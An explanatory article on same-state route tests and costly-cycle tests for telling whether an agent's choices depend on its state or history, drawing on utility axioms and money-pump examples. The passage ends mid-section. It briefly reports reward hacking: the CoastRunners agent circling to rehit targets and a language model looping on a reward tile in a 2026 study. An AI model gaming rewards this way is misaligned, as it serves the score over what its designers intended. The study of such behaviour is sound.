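# Testing whether an agent's choices depend on its present state or on its history: same-state route tests and costly-cycle tests

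## States, histories and the two tests

An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a person, an animal, a program trained by reinforcement learning (learning from numerical rewards), or a language model that carries out tasks. Some agents care only about the situation they end up in, while others also care how they got there and would choose differently in the same situation if they had reached it by a different route. Two kinds of experiment address this difference. A *same-state route test* brings an agent to the same situation by different routes and compares what it does next. A *costly-cycle test* offers an agent a series of trades or moves, each involving some loss, that leads back to where it started.

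Whether an agent's choices depend on its present state or on its history matters to anyone who infers goals from behaviour. Researchers in reinforcement learning usually describe a goal by a reward, a number for each step, and the agent tries to maximise the total. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, warn that a reward function fitted to an agent's choices may describe its preferences badly unless those preferences have a particular structure. Much of that structure concerns how the agent treats its past.

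### Three positions and a fee

Three positions, A, B and C, form a triangle. An agent starts at A with $10 and has six rounds. In each round it can pay $1 to move to either of the other positions, or stay where it is for free.

The *state* is everything about the environment at a given moment that affects what can happen next. Here it consists of the agent's position, its money and the number of rounds left, so the agent starts in state (A, $10, 6) and a move to B takes it to (B, $9, 5). Position alone is not enough, because an agent at A with no money cannot do what an agent at A with $10 can. The *history* is the sequence of states and actions by which the agent reached its present state. A *route* is a particular history leading to the state in which a tester examines the agent. A *policy* is the rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in each situation.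 *Preferences* are rankings of the ways things could go. An observer sees only the agent's actions and has to infer its preferences from them.

Different routes can lead to the same state. Going to B and back costs $2 and takes two rounds, and so does going to C and back, so both trips end at (A, $8, 4). The two possible *laps*, A–B–C–A and A–C–B–A, both end at (A, $7, 3). Agents can also be in the same place at the same time but in different states. An agent that reaches C by way of B has $8 left, while one that goes straight to C and waits a round has $9.

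### Three classes of preference

*State-based preferences* rank courses of action only by the state they end in, given where they start. Suppose an agent starts at A with $10. It values being at B at $2, C at $3 and A at nothing, and otherwise wants only money. Going straight to C leaves it with $9, a gain of $2 (3 + 9 − 10), while going through B leaves it with $8, a gain of $1 (3 + 8 − 10). The agent prefers the direct route only because it ends up a dollar richer. If it got the extra dollar back after going through B, it would be indifferent between the routes.

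*Transition-based preferences* add up a value for each step taken. A second agent enjoys each clockwise move (A to B, B to C, C to A) as much as $2 and gets no pleasure from the reverse moves. After the fee, a clockwise move is worth +1 to it and an anticlockwise move −1. A clockwise lap is therefore worth +3 and an anticlockwise lap −3, so the path matters even though both laps end at (A, $7, 3). But once the agent is at (A, $7, 3), the lap it took doesn't affect what it should do next, because a move to B still adds 1 and a move to C still subtracts 1.

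An agent has *history-dependent preferences* if its ranking of what to do next from a given state depends on how it reached that state. A third agent wants to have been to both B and C, values that at $5, and dislikes paying fees. If it is at (A, $8, 4) after a trip to B, going to C and staying there gives a total of 5 − 3 = 2, while going to B again and staying gives −3. After a trip to C, the two totals are swapped, so the agent chooses B instead of C, even though the state and the available moves are the same.

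### Memorylessness and the utilities it allows

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh formalize these distinctions. Their agent ranks *lotteries*, which are probability distributions over trajectories (finite runs of steps). They begin with the four axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern (VNM). The agent can compare any two lotteries (completeness), and its comparisons are transitive. If one lottery is at least as good as a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, some mixture of the first and third is exactly as good as the second (continuity). Mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, doesn't change their order (independence). If an agent satisfies all four axioms, it ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function, which is unique except for its zero point and its unit.

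The four axioms alone put no limit on how the past enters. In the example that runs through the paper, an agent travels from one state to another through either of two intermediate states and then has two options. An agent that takes one option after the first route and the other option after the second can satisfy every VNM axiom. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh exclude it with a fifth axiom, *memorylessness*. For every state s, every trajectory τ that ends in s, and all lotteries L and M that start from s,

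τ·L ≿ τ·M if and only if L ≿ M.

Here τ·L is τ followed by L, and ≿ means "at least as good as". Under the axiom, putting the same past in front of two continuations never changes which is better. The agents with state-based and transition-based preferences satisfy the axiom, but the agent that wants to have been to both B and C violates it.

The form of the utility function follows in a few lines. Let t be a single step into a state s′. By memorylessness, the agent ranks lotteries from s′ in the same way whether or not t came first. Two expected-utility functions for one ranking can differ only in zero point and unit. So the utility of t followed by a continuation τ must be the utility of τ itself, stretched by some positive factor and shifted by some amount:

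u(t·τ) = r(t) + m(t)u(τ), with m(t) > 0 and u = 0 for the empty trajectory.

The shift r(t) is the step's reward, and m(t) multiplies everything that comes later. These two numbers per step replace a single number for each trajectory. If every policy has a well-defined value, such an agent also has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state. It may have other optimal policies, because a memoryless agent can break exact ties in any way, including by the route it took.

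The multiplier makes memorylessness a weaker condition than it may look. Suppose the round trip A–B–A has a reward of 0 and a multiplier of 2, while A–C–A has a reward of 3 and a multiplier of ½. Back at A, the agent can continue with X, worth 4, or Y, worth 1. After the trip through B, the totals are 8 for X and 2 for Y. After the trip through C, they are 5 and 3.5. X has the higher total after either trip, as memorylessness requires. But which trip is better depends on what follows it. The trip through B is better if the agent continues with X (8 against 5), and the trip through C is better if it continues with Y (3.5 against 2).

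To get the ordinary sum of rewards, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh need a stronger axiom, *additivity*. For trajectories τ₁ and τ₂ ending in s, lotteries L and M starting from s, any other lotteries N and K, and any probability p,

p(τ₁·L) + (1 − p)N ≿ p(τ₁·M) + (1 − p)K if and only if p(τ₂·L) + (1 − p)N ≿ p(τ₂·M) + (1 − p)K.

The agent with multipliers fails this. Offer it a fair coin toss in which heads brings a round trip followed by X and tails brings N, against a toss in which heads brings the same trip followed by Y and tails brings K, where K is worth 3 more than N. If the trip goes to B, X is worth 6 more than Y and the agent takes the first toss. If it goes to C, X is worth only 1.5 more and it takes the second. The agent has to choose between these gambles before it sets out, so a tester who looks only at choices made on arrival will never see the multiplier. Under additivity every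 multiplier can be set to 1, which leaves

u(t·τ) = r(t) + u(τ).

This is the transition-based class. Discounted reward, the usual choice in reinforcement learning, has a constant multiplier γ below 1. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) reports the matching theorem by Bowling and colleagues, who proved that a reward that depends only on the latest experience can represent preferences over policies exactly when those preferences meet the four VNM axioms and a fifth, temporal γ-indifference.

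Abel and Ho also recount a 2021 result, by Abel and other colleagues, that some ways of sorting policies into acceptable and unacceptable cannot be expressed by any single-step reward. The triangle is an example if the rounds never end, the two policies that circle forever in one direction are acceptable, and every policy that shuttles between two positions is unacceptable. Together, the two circuits use each of the six possible moves once, and so do the three shuttles, A–B, B–C and C–A. The average reward per move is therefore the same over the two circuits as over the three shuttles, whatever the rewards are, so at least one shuttle must do at least as well as the worse circuit.

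The strongest of the axioms is *path-obliviousness*. Let L and M start from a state s, and let L′ and M′ start from a possibly different state s′. Suppose L′ leads to the same final states as L with the same probabilities, and M′ to the same final states as M. Then for any lotteries N and K and any probability p,

pL + (1 − p)N ≿ pM + (1 − p)K if and only if pL′ + (1 − p)N ≿ pM′ + (1 − p)K.

Changing the starting point and the whole path of the continuations does not change their ranking, as long as the chances of ending in each state stay the same. It follows that two trajectories τ₁ and τ₂ with the same start and the same end are equally good. If τ₁ replaces L and M′, τ₂ replaces M and L′, and N equals K, then the axiom and independence together imply that τ₁ is at least as good as τ₂ exactly when τ₂ is at least as good as τ₁. By completeness, the agent must then be indifferent between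 them.

If every state is reachable from some state s₀, the VNM axioms and path-obliviousness together are equivalent to a utility of the form

u(τ) = φ(s′) − φ(s)

for a trajectory τ from s to s′. The *potential function* φ attaches a number to each state. To construct it, choose any value for φ(s₀) and add the utility of any path from s₀ to the state in question; the choice of path makes no difference. For the first agent in the triangle, φ is the value of the position plus the money in hand, and a lap is worth −3. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh offer chess and tennis as activities where only the result matters, and figure skating and diving as ones where the performance does.

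Of the three axioms, path-obliviousness implies additivity, which implies memorylessness. A state-based agent is therefore a special case of a transition-based agent, one for which the value of each step is the difference in a potential between the two states it connects.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) uses a slightly looser version of memorylessness that allows *terminal* events, after which the agent is indifferent between all continuations. The multiplier on such an event is zero. For example, an agent that wants only to reach B once may do anything after A–B–A, but heads for B after A–C–A. This counts as dependence on history under the 2022 axiom, but not under the 2025 axiom if the agent treats its first arrival at B as terminal. A tester who finds that an agent has a firm preference after one route and none after the other should suspect a terminal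 event before concluding that the agent's tastes reversed.

### A utility over histories fits any behaviour

A test needs all of these restrictions to be informative. If we ask only whether an agent maximizes some utility function over whole histories, the answer is always yes. We can construct such a function by listing what the agent does after every possible history, then assigning 1 to each action that matches the list and 0 to each that does not. In six rounds of the triangle, the agent scores 6, the highest score any policy can get. If the agent sometimes acts at random, we assign 1 to every action it might take.

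Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, credits the point to Rohin Shah and applies it to a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. The traveller ends up in the same city, $150 poorer. This looks inconsistent to an observer who assumes the traveller has preferences over cities and could have stayed put, but it is consistent if the traveller has preferences over whole histories and likes round trips. Repeating the question does not establish an inconsistency either. An agent that picks B over C, C over A and A over B on three occasions makes each choice after a different history, and each offer becomes part of the history that follows it.

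The VNM axioms still apply to lotteries over whole histories. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) states that preferences over lotteries on finitely many trajectories come from some function that gives each trajectory a number if and only if the preferences meet those axioms. Someone who knew how an agent would rank all such lotteries at a single moment could therefore find a violation, but a tester who watches the agent act over time doesn't have those rankings.

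It would be a mistake to treat preferences over histories as a mere trick for rescuing odd behaviour. Ngo gives the example of an author who wants somebody to read a certain book in every one of the next thousand years. The world at any one moment need not contain enough information to show whether the author succeeded. (Ngo later added that he was no longer confident in the two definitions of coherence he had used, one over momentary states and one over whole histories, though he stood by the broad thrust of the essay.)

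A claim about an agent's values has content only if it limits what those values can depend on. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* considers agents that value only the final state, in a world without chance. Suppose an agent can move to any position at every step for free, but always stays where it is. If this policy is optimal, A must be at least as good as B, because the agent stays at A when it could move to B. B must also be at least as good as A, because the agent stays at B when it could move to A. The same reasoning applies to C, so the policy is optimal only if all the positions are equally good. With the triangle's $1 fee, it is optimal only if no two positions differ in value by more than $1.

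If rewards are allowed at earlier steps, this content disappears again, because one can reward each action the agent takes. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh make the same observation about single policies: a reward of +1 for the prescribed action in each state and −1 for any other makes any deterministic policy that depends only on the state optimal. An agent's use of its past can therefore refute the claim that it maximizes a sum of rewards, but a strange, consistent habit of moving round the triangle cannot.

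### Fixing the state in advance

One can just as easily put the history into the state instead of extending the utility function to cover the history. If the triangle's state includes two marks, one for "has been to B" and one for "has been to C", the third agent's round trips no longer end in the same state, because (A, $8, 4, B only) and (A, $8, 4, C only) are now different. Its preferences also have a potential, equal to money in hand plus 5 if both marks are present. The agent's preferences are now state-based rather than history-dependent, although its behaviour has not changed. The same method works for the clockwise agent if the state includes a count of clockwise moves. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh suggest adding information from the past to the state when an agent's goals do not fit the memorylessness axiom.

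Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, works out how much of the past one has to add. The agent in this model decides how much to consume in each period, while a physical state changes according to fixed probabilities. Haskell merges two histories when three conditions hold:

- They end in the same physical state.
- The agent is indifferent between them under every continuation plan they have in common.
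- They remain equivalent after every common one-step extension.

Given axioms that include dynamic consistency (roughly, that the agent will later agree with its present plans) and a technical richness condition, the merged histories form a state from which one can compute the agent's preferences step by step. Haskell also proves that this state is the coarsest that works, meaning that any other summary of the past that allows one to compute the same utilities distinguishes every pair of histories that this one does.

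The same conditions apply to the triangle, where there are 3⁴ = 81 possible histories after four rounds. For the agent that wants to have been to both B and C, only position, money, time and which of the two it has visited matter, and the visits add at most four cases. The routes A–B–A–C–A and A–C–A–B–A merge because both lead to (A, $6, 2) with both visits made. The routes A–B–A and A–C–A do not merge, because the agent has visited only B on the first and only C on the second.

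A route test cannot show that an agent meets Haskell's second condition, which requires the agent to value the same plan equally after two different pasts, such as a traumatic one and an elating one. The agent's choices on arrival show only how it ranks its options after each past. Two histories could therefore lead to identical choices in every later situation and still be distinct in Haskell's sense.

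A tester needs to define the state before examining the agent's preferences. Haskell derives the state from those preferences, which is the right order for computing what a known agent should do. An experimenter who did the same would never find history dependence, because any sign of it would lead them to add more detail to the state. Eventually every history would become its own state, so no two routes would lead to the same state and no agent would return to its starting state. Ngo notes that the real world is already like this, since the traveller comes home slightly older, perhaps sunburned, with new memories and the sun in a different place. The same problem arises in philosophical debates about rational choice. Filipović's *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* discusses John Broome's objection that any requirement of rationality can be saved from a counterexample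 by describing the outcomes more finely, but that the requirement may then forbid nothing.

Defining the state too coarsely can make an agent's choices seem to depend on its history when they don't. Suppose a tester records only the agent's position, and the agent has a firm rule of keeping at least $8. After two rounds of waiting at A, it has $10 and will pay to move, but after a trip to B and back it has $8 and won't. The tester would see two different choices in the same recorded state and attribute the difference to the past, although the agent was responding to how much money it currently had.

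The tester must therefore define the state before the experiment starts. The tester can use the definition given for the triangle, in which the state includes whatever affects which actions are available or what will follow from them, including money and time, but not a bare record of the route. Similarly, in Haskell's treatment of constraints, if the past limits what an agent may do, the state has to include that limit even where the agent's preferences ignore it.

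It is hard to decide whether an agent's memory should count as part of its state. Ngo would include it, because otherwise a detour made to gather information looks like incoherence. If the tester leaves it out, two agents in the same state may know different things, and the experiment has to control for what each learned on its route. Similarly, in Haskell's model, where memory affects both an agent's expectations and its tastes, behaviour may not be enough to show which of the two explains a choice.

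### The two tests

In a same-state route test, the tester brings the agent to the same state by two or more routes and compares what it chooses next. In the triangle, the routes could be A–B–A and A–C–A, which meet at (A, $8, 4). The test is also called a path-reversal test when the routes pass through the same positions in opposite orders, as the two laps to (A, $7, 3) do.

In a costly-cycle test, the tester offers the agent a series of moves or trades that leads back to where it started, with a cost at each step. The tester records whether the agent accepts, how far it goes and how many laps it completes. An agent that accepts a full lap of the triangle returns to A with $7 instead of $10, although it could have stayed at A for free. The design comes from the money pump, a thought experiment that philosophers use to argue that cyclic preferences are irrational.

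## Which kinds of agent each test can tell apart

The agent that enjoys clockwise moves gives different results in the two tests. In the same-state route test, it moves from (A, $8, 4) to B whether the tester brought it there through B or through C, because the move is worth $2 to it and costs $1. In the costly-cycle test, it accepts one lap and then another. After six rounds it is back at A with $4, although it could have stayed there and kept its $10.

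The results differ because the route test checks whether the agent is memoryless, while the cycle test checks whether it has a potential function that increases with money. A memoryless agent can lack such a function.

Agents that earn a reward at each step often lack such a function. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a reinforcement-learning agent that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners, where players score by hitting targets along the course rather than by making progress around it. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It kept catching fire and hitting other boats, yet it scored 20 percent more on average than human players. Each circle looks like a waste of time to an observer who thinks the agent wants to finish the race, but it earns the agent more reward.

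*Policy invariance under reward transformations* shows that a designer can add step rewards without changing which policies are best if the reward added for each move equals the change in some potential, a function of the state. Any other addition may make a worse policy optimal, unless the designer knows more about the environment. For example, to get a robot to the end of a corridor, a designer might add 1 point for each step forward. If the robot loses no points for stepping back, it can go back and forth forever, gaining a point per round trip. If it loses a point for each step back, every round trip adds up to zero.

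### Why a state-based agent never pays for a lap

Suppose a state-based agent values the three positions at φ(A), φ(B) and φ(C) dollars, otherwise wants only money, and has to pay a fee p for each move. It accepts a move only if the gain in potential exceeds the fee. To go all the way round, it would need

φ(B) − φ(A) > p,

φ(C) − φ(B) > p,

φ(A) − φ(C) > p.

Adding the three inequalities cancels everything on the left and leaves 0 > 3p. This is false for any positive fee p, so the agent must refuse at least one of the moves. It may well accept the other two. For example, if A is worth nothing, B $2 and C $4, and the fee is $1, the agent goes from A to B, then from B to C, and stays there.

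The tester doesn't have to charge for every move. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) opens with a version in which an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The agent starts with A, swaps it for C and then C for B at no charge, and pays a small sum p to get A back. For a state-based agent, the three inequalities would add up to 0 > p, which is also impossible.

Nor does a dollar have to be worth the same to the agent however many it has. If Φ(A, m) is the potential of being at A with m dollars, and time makes no difference, the three acceptances form a chain:

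Φ(A, m) < Φ(B, m − p) < Φ(C, m − 2p) < Φ(A, m − 3p).

The agent would then rather be at A with less money than at A with more, so a paid lap rules out only potentials in which more money is better. A tester who isn't sure that the agent cares about money can offer it a choice between the two laps instead. Both laps end at (A, $7, 3), so every state-based agent values them equally, however it values money. The clockwise agent would pay up to $6 to go one way round rather than the other.

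The inequalities describe an agent that judges each trade on its own. An agent that plans ahead may accept a losing move to reach a good position later, but it won't plan a whole lap, since waiting at A for three rounds leaves it in the same place at the same time with $3 more. It can still complete a lap without planning to, for instance if it pays to reach C for a prize that turns out not to be there.

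Small errors also affect what the tests can show. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* notes that its result about state-based agents extends to approximately optimal ones, and the same goes for laps. If an agent overlooks losses of up to e dollars per trade, each acceptance shows only that the gain exceeds p − e. The sum becomes 0 > 3(p − e), which is impossible only if p is at least e. An agent that ignores losses under 5 cents could keep completing laps at a fee of 1 cent per trade and still have a potential function.

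### Adding up prices round the loop

A fixed fee gets only a yes or a no. A tester learns more by finding the most the agent would pay for each move, and counting the price as negative if the agent would have to receive money to make the move. Here are the prices, in dollars, for three agents:

| Agent | A to B | B to C | C to A | Clockwise sum | Anticlockwise sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-based | 4 | 2 | −6 | 0 | 0 |
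| Cyclic preferences | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | −6 |
| Dislikes switching | 3 | 1 | −7 | −3 | −3 |

The state-based agent values A at $0, B at $4 and C at $6. Its price for each move is the difference between the values of the two positions, so its prices sum to zero round the loop in either direction. The agent with cyclic preferences values each position $2 more than the one before it, however many times it goes round. The agent that dislikes switching values the positions as the state-based agent does but subtracts $1 for each move, so its prices sum to −$3 in either direction.

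A tester who has both sums can separate cyclic tastes from a dislike of switching, assuming that moving is equally bothersome in both directions. Half the difference between the sums measures the cyclic part, which is 6 for the second agent and 0 for the other two. The average of the sums, with its sign reversed, measures the bother of three moves. Suppose an agent has the cyclic tastes in the table but also finds each move $3 worth of bother. Its clockwise prices are −1 each and its anticlockwise prices −5 each, so it refuses every trade at any fee, and a tester who only offered trades might take it for a state-based agent. Its sums are −3 and −15, and half the difference between them is still 6.

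If the sum of the prices is positive, someone can profit from the agent even if no single fee, charged for every move, would get it all the way round the cycle. For example, prices of $5, $4 and −$3 add up to $6. The agent won't pay anything for the third move, but an exploiter can charge it nearly $5 and nearly $4 for the first two and pay it a little over $3 to make the third.

The psychologist Sarah Lichtenstein did something similar with a student in an interview whose transcript is credited to Lichtenstein and Slovic. Bet A offered an 11 in 36 chance of winning 1,600 points and otherwise lost 150. Bet B offered a 35 in 36 chance of winning 400 and otherwise lost 100. On average, A is worth about 385 points and B about 386. The student chose B over A all three times, but his latest valuation of A was 550 points, and he valued B at 400. Lichtenstein talked him through the consequences.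 He would pay her 550 points for A, swap A for B, which he preferred, and sell B back to her for 401. He would again hold neither bet but have 149 fewer points.

Economists look for such sums in shopping records, without offering trades. *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (2026) gives the example of a consumer who buys three bundles of goods at three different sets of prices. On one occasion the consumer pays 11 for the first bundle when the second would have cost 8. On another, the consumer pays 9 for the second when the first would have cost 7. Someone who could buy each bundle at the lower price and sell it to the consumer at the higher one would spend 15 and take in 20, a gain of 5. A longer cycle through all three bundles would yield 7. The index averages the consumer's losses over all such cycles in the data. But the purchases happen at different times, so a consumer whose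 tastes changed between them could leave the same record as one whose tastes were cyclic all along.

### Predicted results for five agents

The table assumes that the agents don't choose at random, that they understand the offers, and that they prefer more money to less.

| Agent | Same-state route test | Costly-cycle test |
|---|---|---|
| State-based | Same choice after every route, ties aside | May accept some moves, but never pays for a full lap |
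| Step-reward | Same choice after every route, ties aside | Laps if the rewards round the loop exceed the fees |
| Memoryless, with cyclic preferences | Same choice after every route | Laps as long as each fee is below its price for the move |
| Wants to visit every position once | Different choices if the routes took it to different positions | Accepts moves to new positions; completes at most one lap |
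| Follows the refusal rule | May choose differently, depending on what it turned down on the way | Never completes a lap |

Identical choices in the route test are compatible with each of the first three agents, so they don't show that an agent cares only about where it ends up. The result can also depend on which routes the tester compares. Suppose the agent that wants to visit every position once values each new position at $2. Comparing the round trips A–B–A and A–C–A reveals its dependence on history. But after a full lap in either direction, it has visited every position and stays at A, so a tester who compared only the two laps would see no difference.

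In the cycle test, the same agent moves to B and then to C, gaining $1 each time, and stops because a third move would return it to a position it has already visited. It completes a lap only if it has another reason to be at A. The agent in the last row never takes an option worse than one it turned down earlier, a rule from *There are no coherence theorems*. It won't finish a lap, because it would end at A with $7 after turning down A with $10.

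Neither test separates a step-reward agent from a memoryless agent with cyclic preferences, since both may keep paying to go around the cycle. A tester can separate them by offering a full lap of three moves as a single $3 package. The step-reward agent buys it because it values each clockwise move at $2. The agent with cyclic preferences declines because it cares about which position it holds, and the package would return it to A with $7 instead of $10.

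The same distinction arises in *Real-world examples of money-pumping?*, an online discussion whose contributors disagree about whether a habitual gambler is the victim of a money pump or a customer paying for excitement. One contributor's mother takes $40 to the casino, plays 5-cent slot machines for fun, and about one time in four comes home with more than she took. She has in effect bought the package. A gambler who wants to quit and can't would presumably turn the package down if they could decide beforehand.

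The table leaves out agents that choose differently in the same state and also keep cycling until their money runs out. An agent that never goes straight back to the position it just left does both. After A–B–C–A it has come from C, so it goes to B, and after A–C–B–A it has come from B, so it goes to C. A tester therefore cannot predict the result of one test from the result of the other.

There is some evidence that the third row describes real agents. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) examines how often language models satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. Under this condition, if a model picks A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time, it must pick A over C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. For nearly every combination of model and dataset, the violations were larger than random noise around a single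 coherent ranking could explain. However, a model can violate the condition without having a cycle. For example, a model that picks A over B 70 percent of the time, B over C 80 percent and A over C 60 percent violates it, but its majority choices still rank A first and C last. For a cycle, it would have to pick C over A more than half the time.

### What the number of laps shows

Suppose an agent decides whether to trade based only on the position it holds, and always makes the same choice at a given position. If it completes one lap, it has accepted trades at A, B and C, so it will keep accepting them until its money or the rounds run out. With $10, a $1 fee per trade and no limit on rounds, it makes ten trades, or three laps and one step, and ends at B with no money. With only six rounds, it stops after two laps because the rounds have run out, so a tester learns nothing from its stopping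 there.

If such an agent stops early, with money left and offers still open, something other than its position must have affected its choice. This could be its wealth, the time, a memory of earlier laps, its beliefs about where the offers will lead, or something it has learned. For example, an agent with cyclic preferences that always keeps $5 in reserve stops at C after five moves. Haskell mentions that a stock of habit, built up by past consumption, can also change preferences.

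Wealth and time belong to the state, so stopping early doesn't show that an agent's preferences depend on its history. Suppose an agent completes one lap of the triangle and refuses to go on from (A, $7, 3). The tester can start a fresh copy of the agent in that state. If the copy also refuses, wealth or time is enough to explain the refusal. If the copy accepts, the lap itself made the difference, through memory, learning or a preference about the past.

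People quickly learn from these tests. After one imaginary cycle, Lichtenstein's student laughed and asked how many times they were going to do this. Lichtenstein said she could continue indefinitely if he stuck to his stated answers, and he replied that he might change something. *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007) describes a 1990 experiment by Chu and Chu, who put people with inconsistent answers of this kind through losing cycles of trades. The participants soon gave answers that nobody could exploit, and they applied the lesson to new pairs of bets. Cherry and Shogren later got similar effects just by using hypothetical examples to teach people about money pumps.

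Loomes and colleagues ran repeated markets in which nobody exploited individual participants, and the inconsistency between choices and valuations did not fade. People seem to become more consistent in large part because they see their losses. A person who stops after one cycle may therefore have started the test with cyclic preferences and lost them, or at least stopped acting on them, because of the test.

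Repeating a costly cycle many times is also ambiguous evidence. One contributor to the discussion of real-world money pumps knew of a man who would buy a new games console, find he couldn't pay his rent, sell the console at a loss, and do the same again a few months later. Other contributors blamed bad budgeting or a very short planning horizon. He wanted the console when he had money and the money when his rent was due, so his preferences needn't have been cyclic at any one time.

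Language models can also move in cycles. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, put several models in Boat Race, a small grid with a circuit and arrow tiles that give a reward. The prompt did not explain the goal, and the models received a record of only the last four steps. GPT-5-mini repeatedly stepped onto one arrow tile and straight back off it. In the illustrated episode, this loop began after step 36 of at most 50, and the model continued even after writing in its reasoning that it had been oscillating. Four steps cover only two trips round a two-cell loop, so the record is the same on the third trip as on the sixth. Qwen3-235B-Thinking went round the whole circuit instead. Both patterns earned step rewards, so neither is evidence of cyclic preferences.

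### Different endings and different choices

An agent's starting point can affect where it ends up even if its past never affects its choices. Suppose B is worth 50 cents more than A, and each move costs $1. An agent that starts at A stays there because the move to B isn't worth the fee, and an agent that starts at B stays at B. They end in different places only because they started in different states. If a tester put either agent in the other's state, it would do what the other did. A fee for moving is enough to produce this result, and so is the agent's own dislike of moving.

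*Why Subagents?* describes an agent that won't trade a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or mushroom for pepperoni. It prefers either to plain cheese, and a pizza with both toppings to all the others. If it starts with plain cheese, it accepts whichever of pepperoni and mushroom it is offered first, then refuses the other. The order of the offers therefore affects which pizza it ends up with, even though its answer to each offer depends only on the pizza it has at the time. A same-state route test would bring the agent to the same pizza in two ways, for example to both toppings by way of pepperoni and by way of mushroom, and would find no difference in its next choice.

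In the essay's other example, the agent does choose differently in the same place. A traveller prefers New York to Boston when coming from Washington, but Boston to New York when coming from Philadelphia. *Why Subagents?* removes this dependence on history by adding the previous city to the state. A tester who has already defined the state by the city, the money and the time left should count the changed preference as dependence on history.

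*Why Subagents?* describes how two sequences of trades can return a financial market to the same prices but leave different traders rich. If the first enriches people who like to hold oil and the second enriches people who like to hold wheat, the market as a whole will hold different things at the same prices. A costly-cycle test would find nothing, because each trader refuses any cycle of trades that loses money, and so the market does too. *Why Not Subagents?*, a later post, also concludes that nobody can exploit such a market, although the market does not maximize any utility function of its own. A route test would find a difference if the tester recorded only prices, but not if the recorded state included each trader's wealth.

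## How to run a same-state route test

A same-state route test takes six steps:

1. List the variables that make up the state.
2. Find two or more routes that end with every variable equal.
3. Save a snapshot of the environment at the end of each route and check that the snapshots match.
4. Fix one menu of next actions and offer it after every route.
5. Run each route many times, with a fresh copy of the agent each time.
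6. Compare how often the agent picks each action after each route.

In the triangle, the list has only three entries: position, money and rounds left. A simulated investment fund needs many more, such as cash, shares held, current prices, the date and any pending orders. For an animal, the list should include hunger, because the same meal benefits a hungry animal more than a full one. In *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik trace some apparently irrational choices to the animal's condition when it chooses.

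Most simulators can save their full contents to a file, so the tester can compare two snapshots entry by entry. A mismatch often reveals something missing from the list, such as a timer that blocks an action for a few rounds after its last use. Some mismatches are harmless, such as a log of past moves that nothing later depends on. The random-number generator's internal state affects later random outcomes, so the tester can reseed it at random when the agent arrives. A stricter method is to load the same snapshot at the end of every run, so that only the agent's experience differs.

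The menu's wording and prices have to stay the same too. Language models often favour an option because of its place in a list, so the tester should shuffle the order in the same way after every route. A memoryless agent may also break a near-tie according to the route it took, so if the choices differ, the tester can repeat the test with a few cents added to one option, and then to the other. If the difference came from a near-tie, the agent will, after every route, take whichever option has the extra money.

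### Reaching C in two ways

One copy of the agent starts at A with $10 and six rounds, and the tester moves it to B and then to C. Another copy starts at B, also with $10 and six rounds, and the tester moves it to A and then to C. Each full route costs $2 and takes two rounds, so both copies end at C with $8 and four rounds left. The tester then offers each copy the same two moves, to A or to B, for $1 each. Staying at C is not an option.

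| Agent | After A–B–C | After B–A–C |
|---|---|---|
| State-based, values B above A | Moves to B | Moves to B |
| Enjoys clockwise moves | Moves to A | Moves to A |
| Wants to have been to both B and C | Either | Either |
| Never goes straight back to the position it just left | Moves to A | Moves to B |
| Wants to return to where it started | Moves to A | Moves to B |

Most agents will be less regular than this. Suppose an agent tries never to go straight back but slips one time in ten. It moves to A in about 90 of 100 runs after A–B–C and in about 10 of 100 after B–A–C, a difference of 80 percentage points. A state-based agent that prefers B and slips equally often moves to A in about 10 of 100 runs after either route. The tester needs more runs to detect smaller differences.

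The agent that avoids going straight back and the agent that wants to return to its start make the same choices here. Both move to A after A–B–C and to B after B–A–C. To tell them apart, the tester can add a move to each route. A–B–A–C and B–A–B–C both end at (C, $7, 3). After A–B–A–C, the agent that wants to return to its start still moves to A, while the one that won't go straight back moves to B. After B–A–B–C, the first agent moves to B and the second moves to A. A single pair of routes can show that an agent's choices depend on its past, but the tester usually needs more pairs to find out which part of the past matters.

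### Which routes to compare

The routes A–B–C and B–A–C pass through the same positions, cost the same and take the same time. If the agent chooses differently after them, the difference must come from the order of the positions, including where the agent started and which position it left last. The agent can't be reacting to having visited B, because both routes include B. The test therefore misses any preference about which positions the agent has visited, as does a comparison of the two laps.

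Routes that share less, such as the round trips A–B–A and A–C–A, are more likely to reveal some dependence on the past, but they make it harder to identify the cause. The agent is also more likely to learn different things about the world from them. It makes sense to start with very different routes and, if the agent's choices differ, then try pairs that differ in only one respect.

The tester can also compare a route with no route at all, as the memorylessness axiom of Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh does. The tester places a fresh copy of the agent at (C, $8, 4) and offers it the usual two moves to get a baseline. If fresh copies move to B in 90 runs of 100, and so do the copies that came by B–A–C, the tester can look more closely at what A–B–C changed.

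### Routes the agent chose and routes it was forced along

If agents choose their own routes, the test can find a difference even when the past has no effect. Suppose a tester trains 100 copies of an agent from different random starting points. Fifty end up liking B and fifty liking C, and none of them uses its past. The tester lets each copy choose a round trip from A to either B or C. In each group, 40 copies go to the place they like and 10 go to the other.

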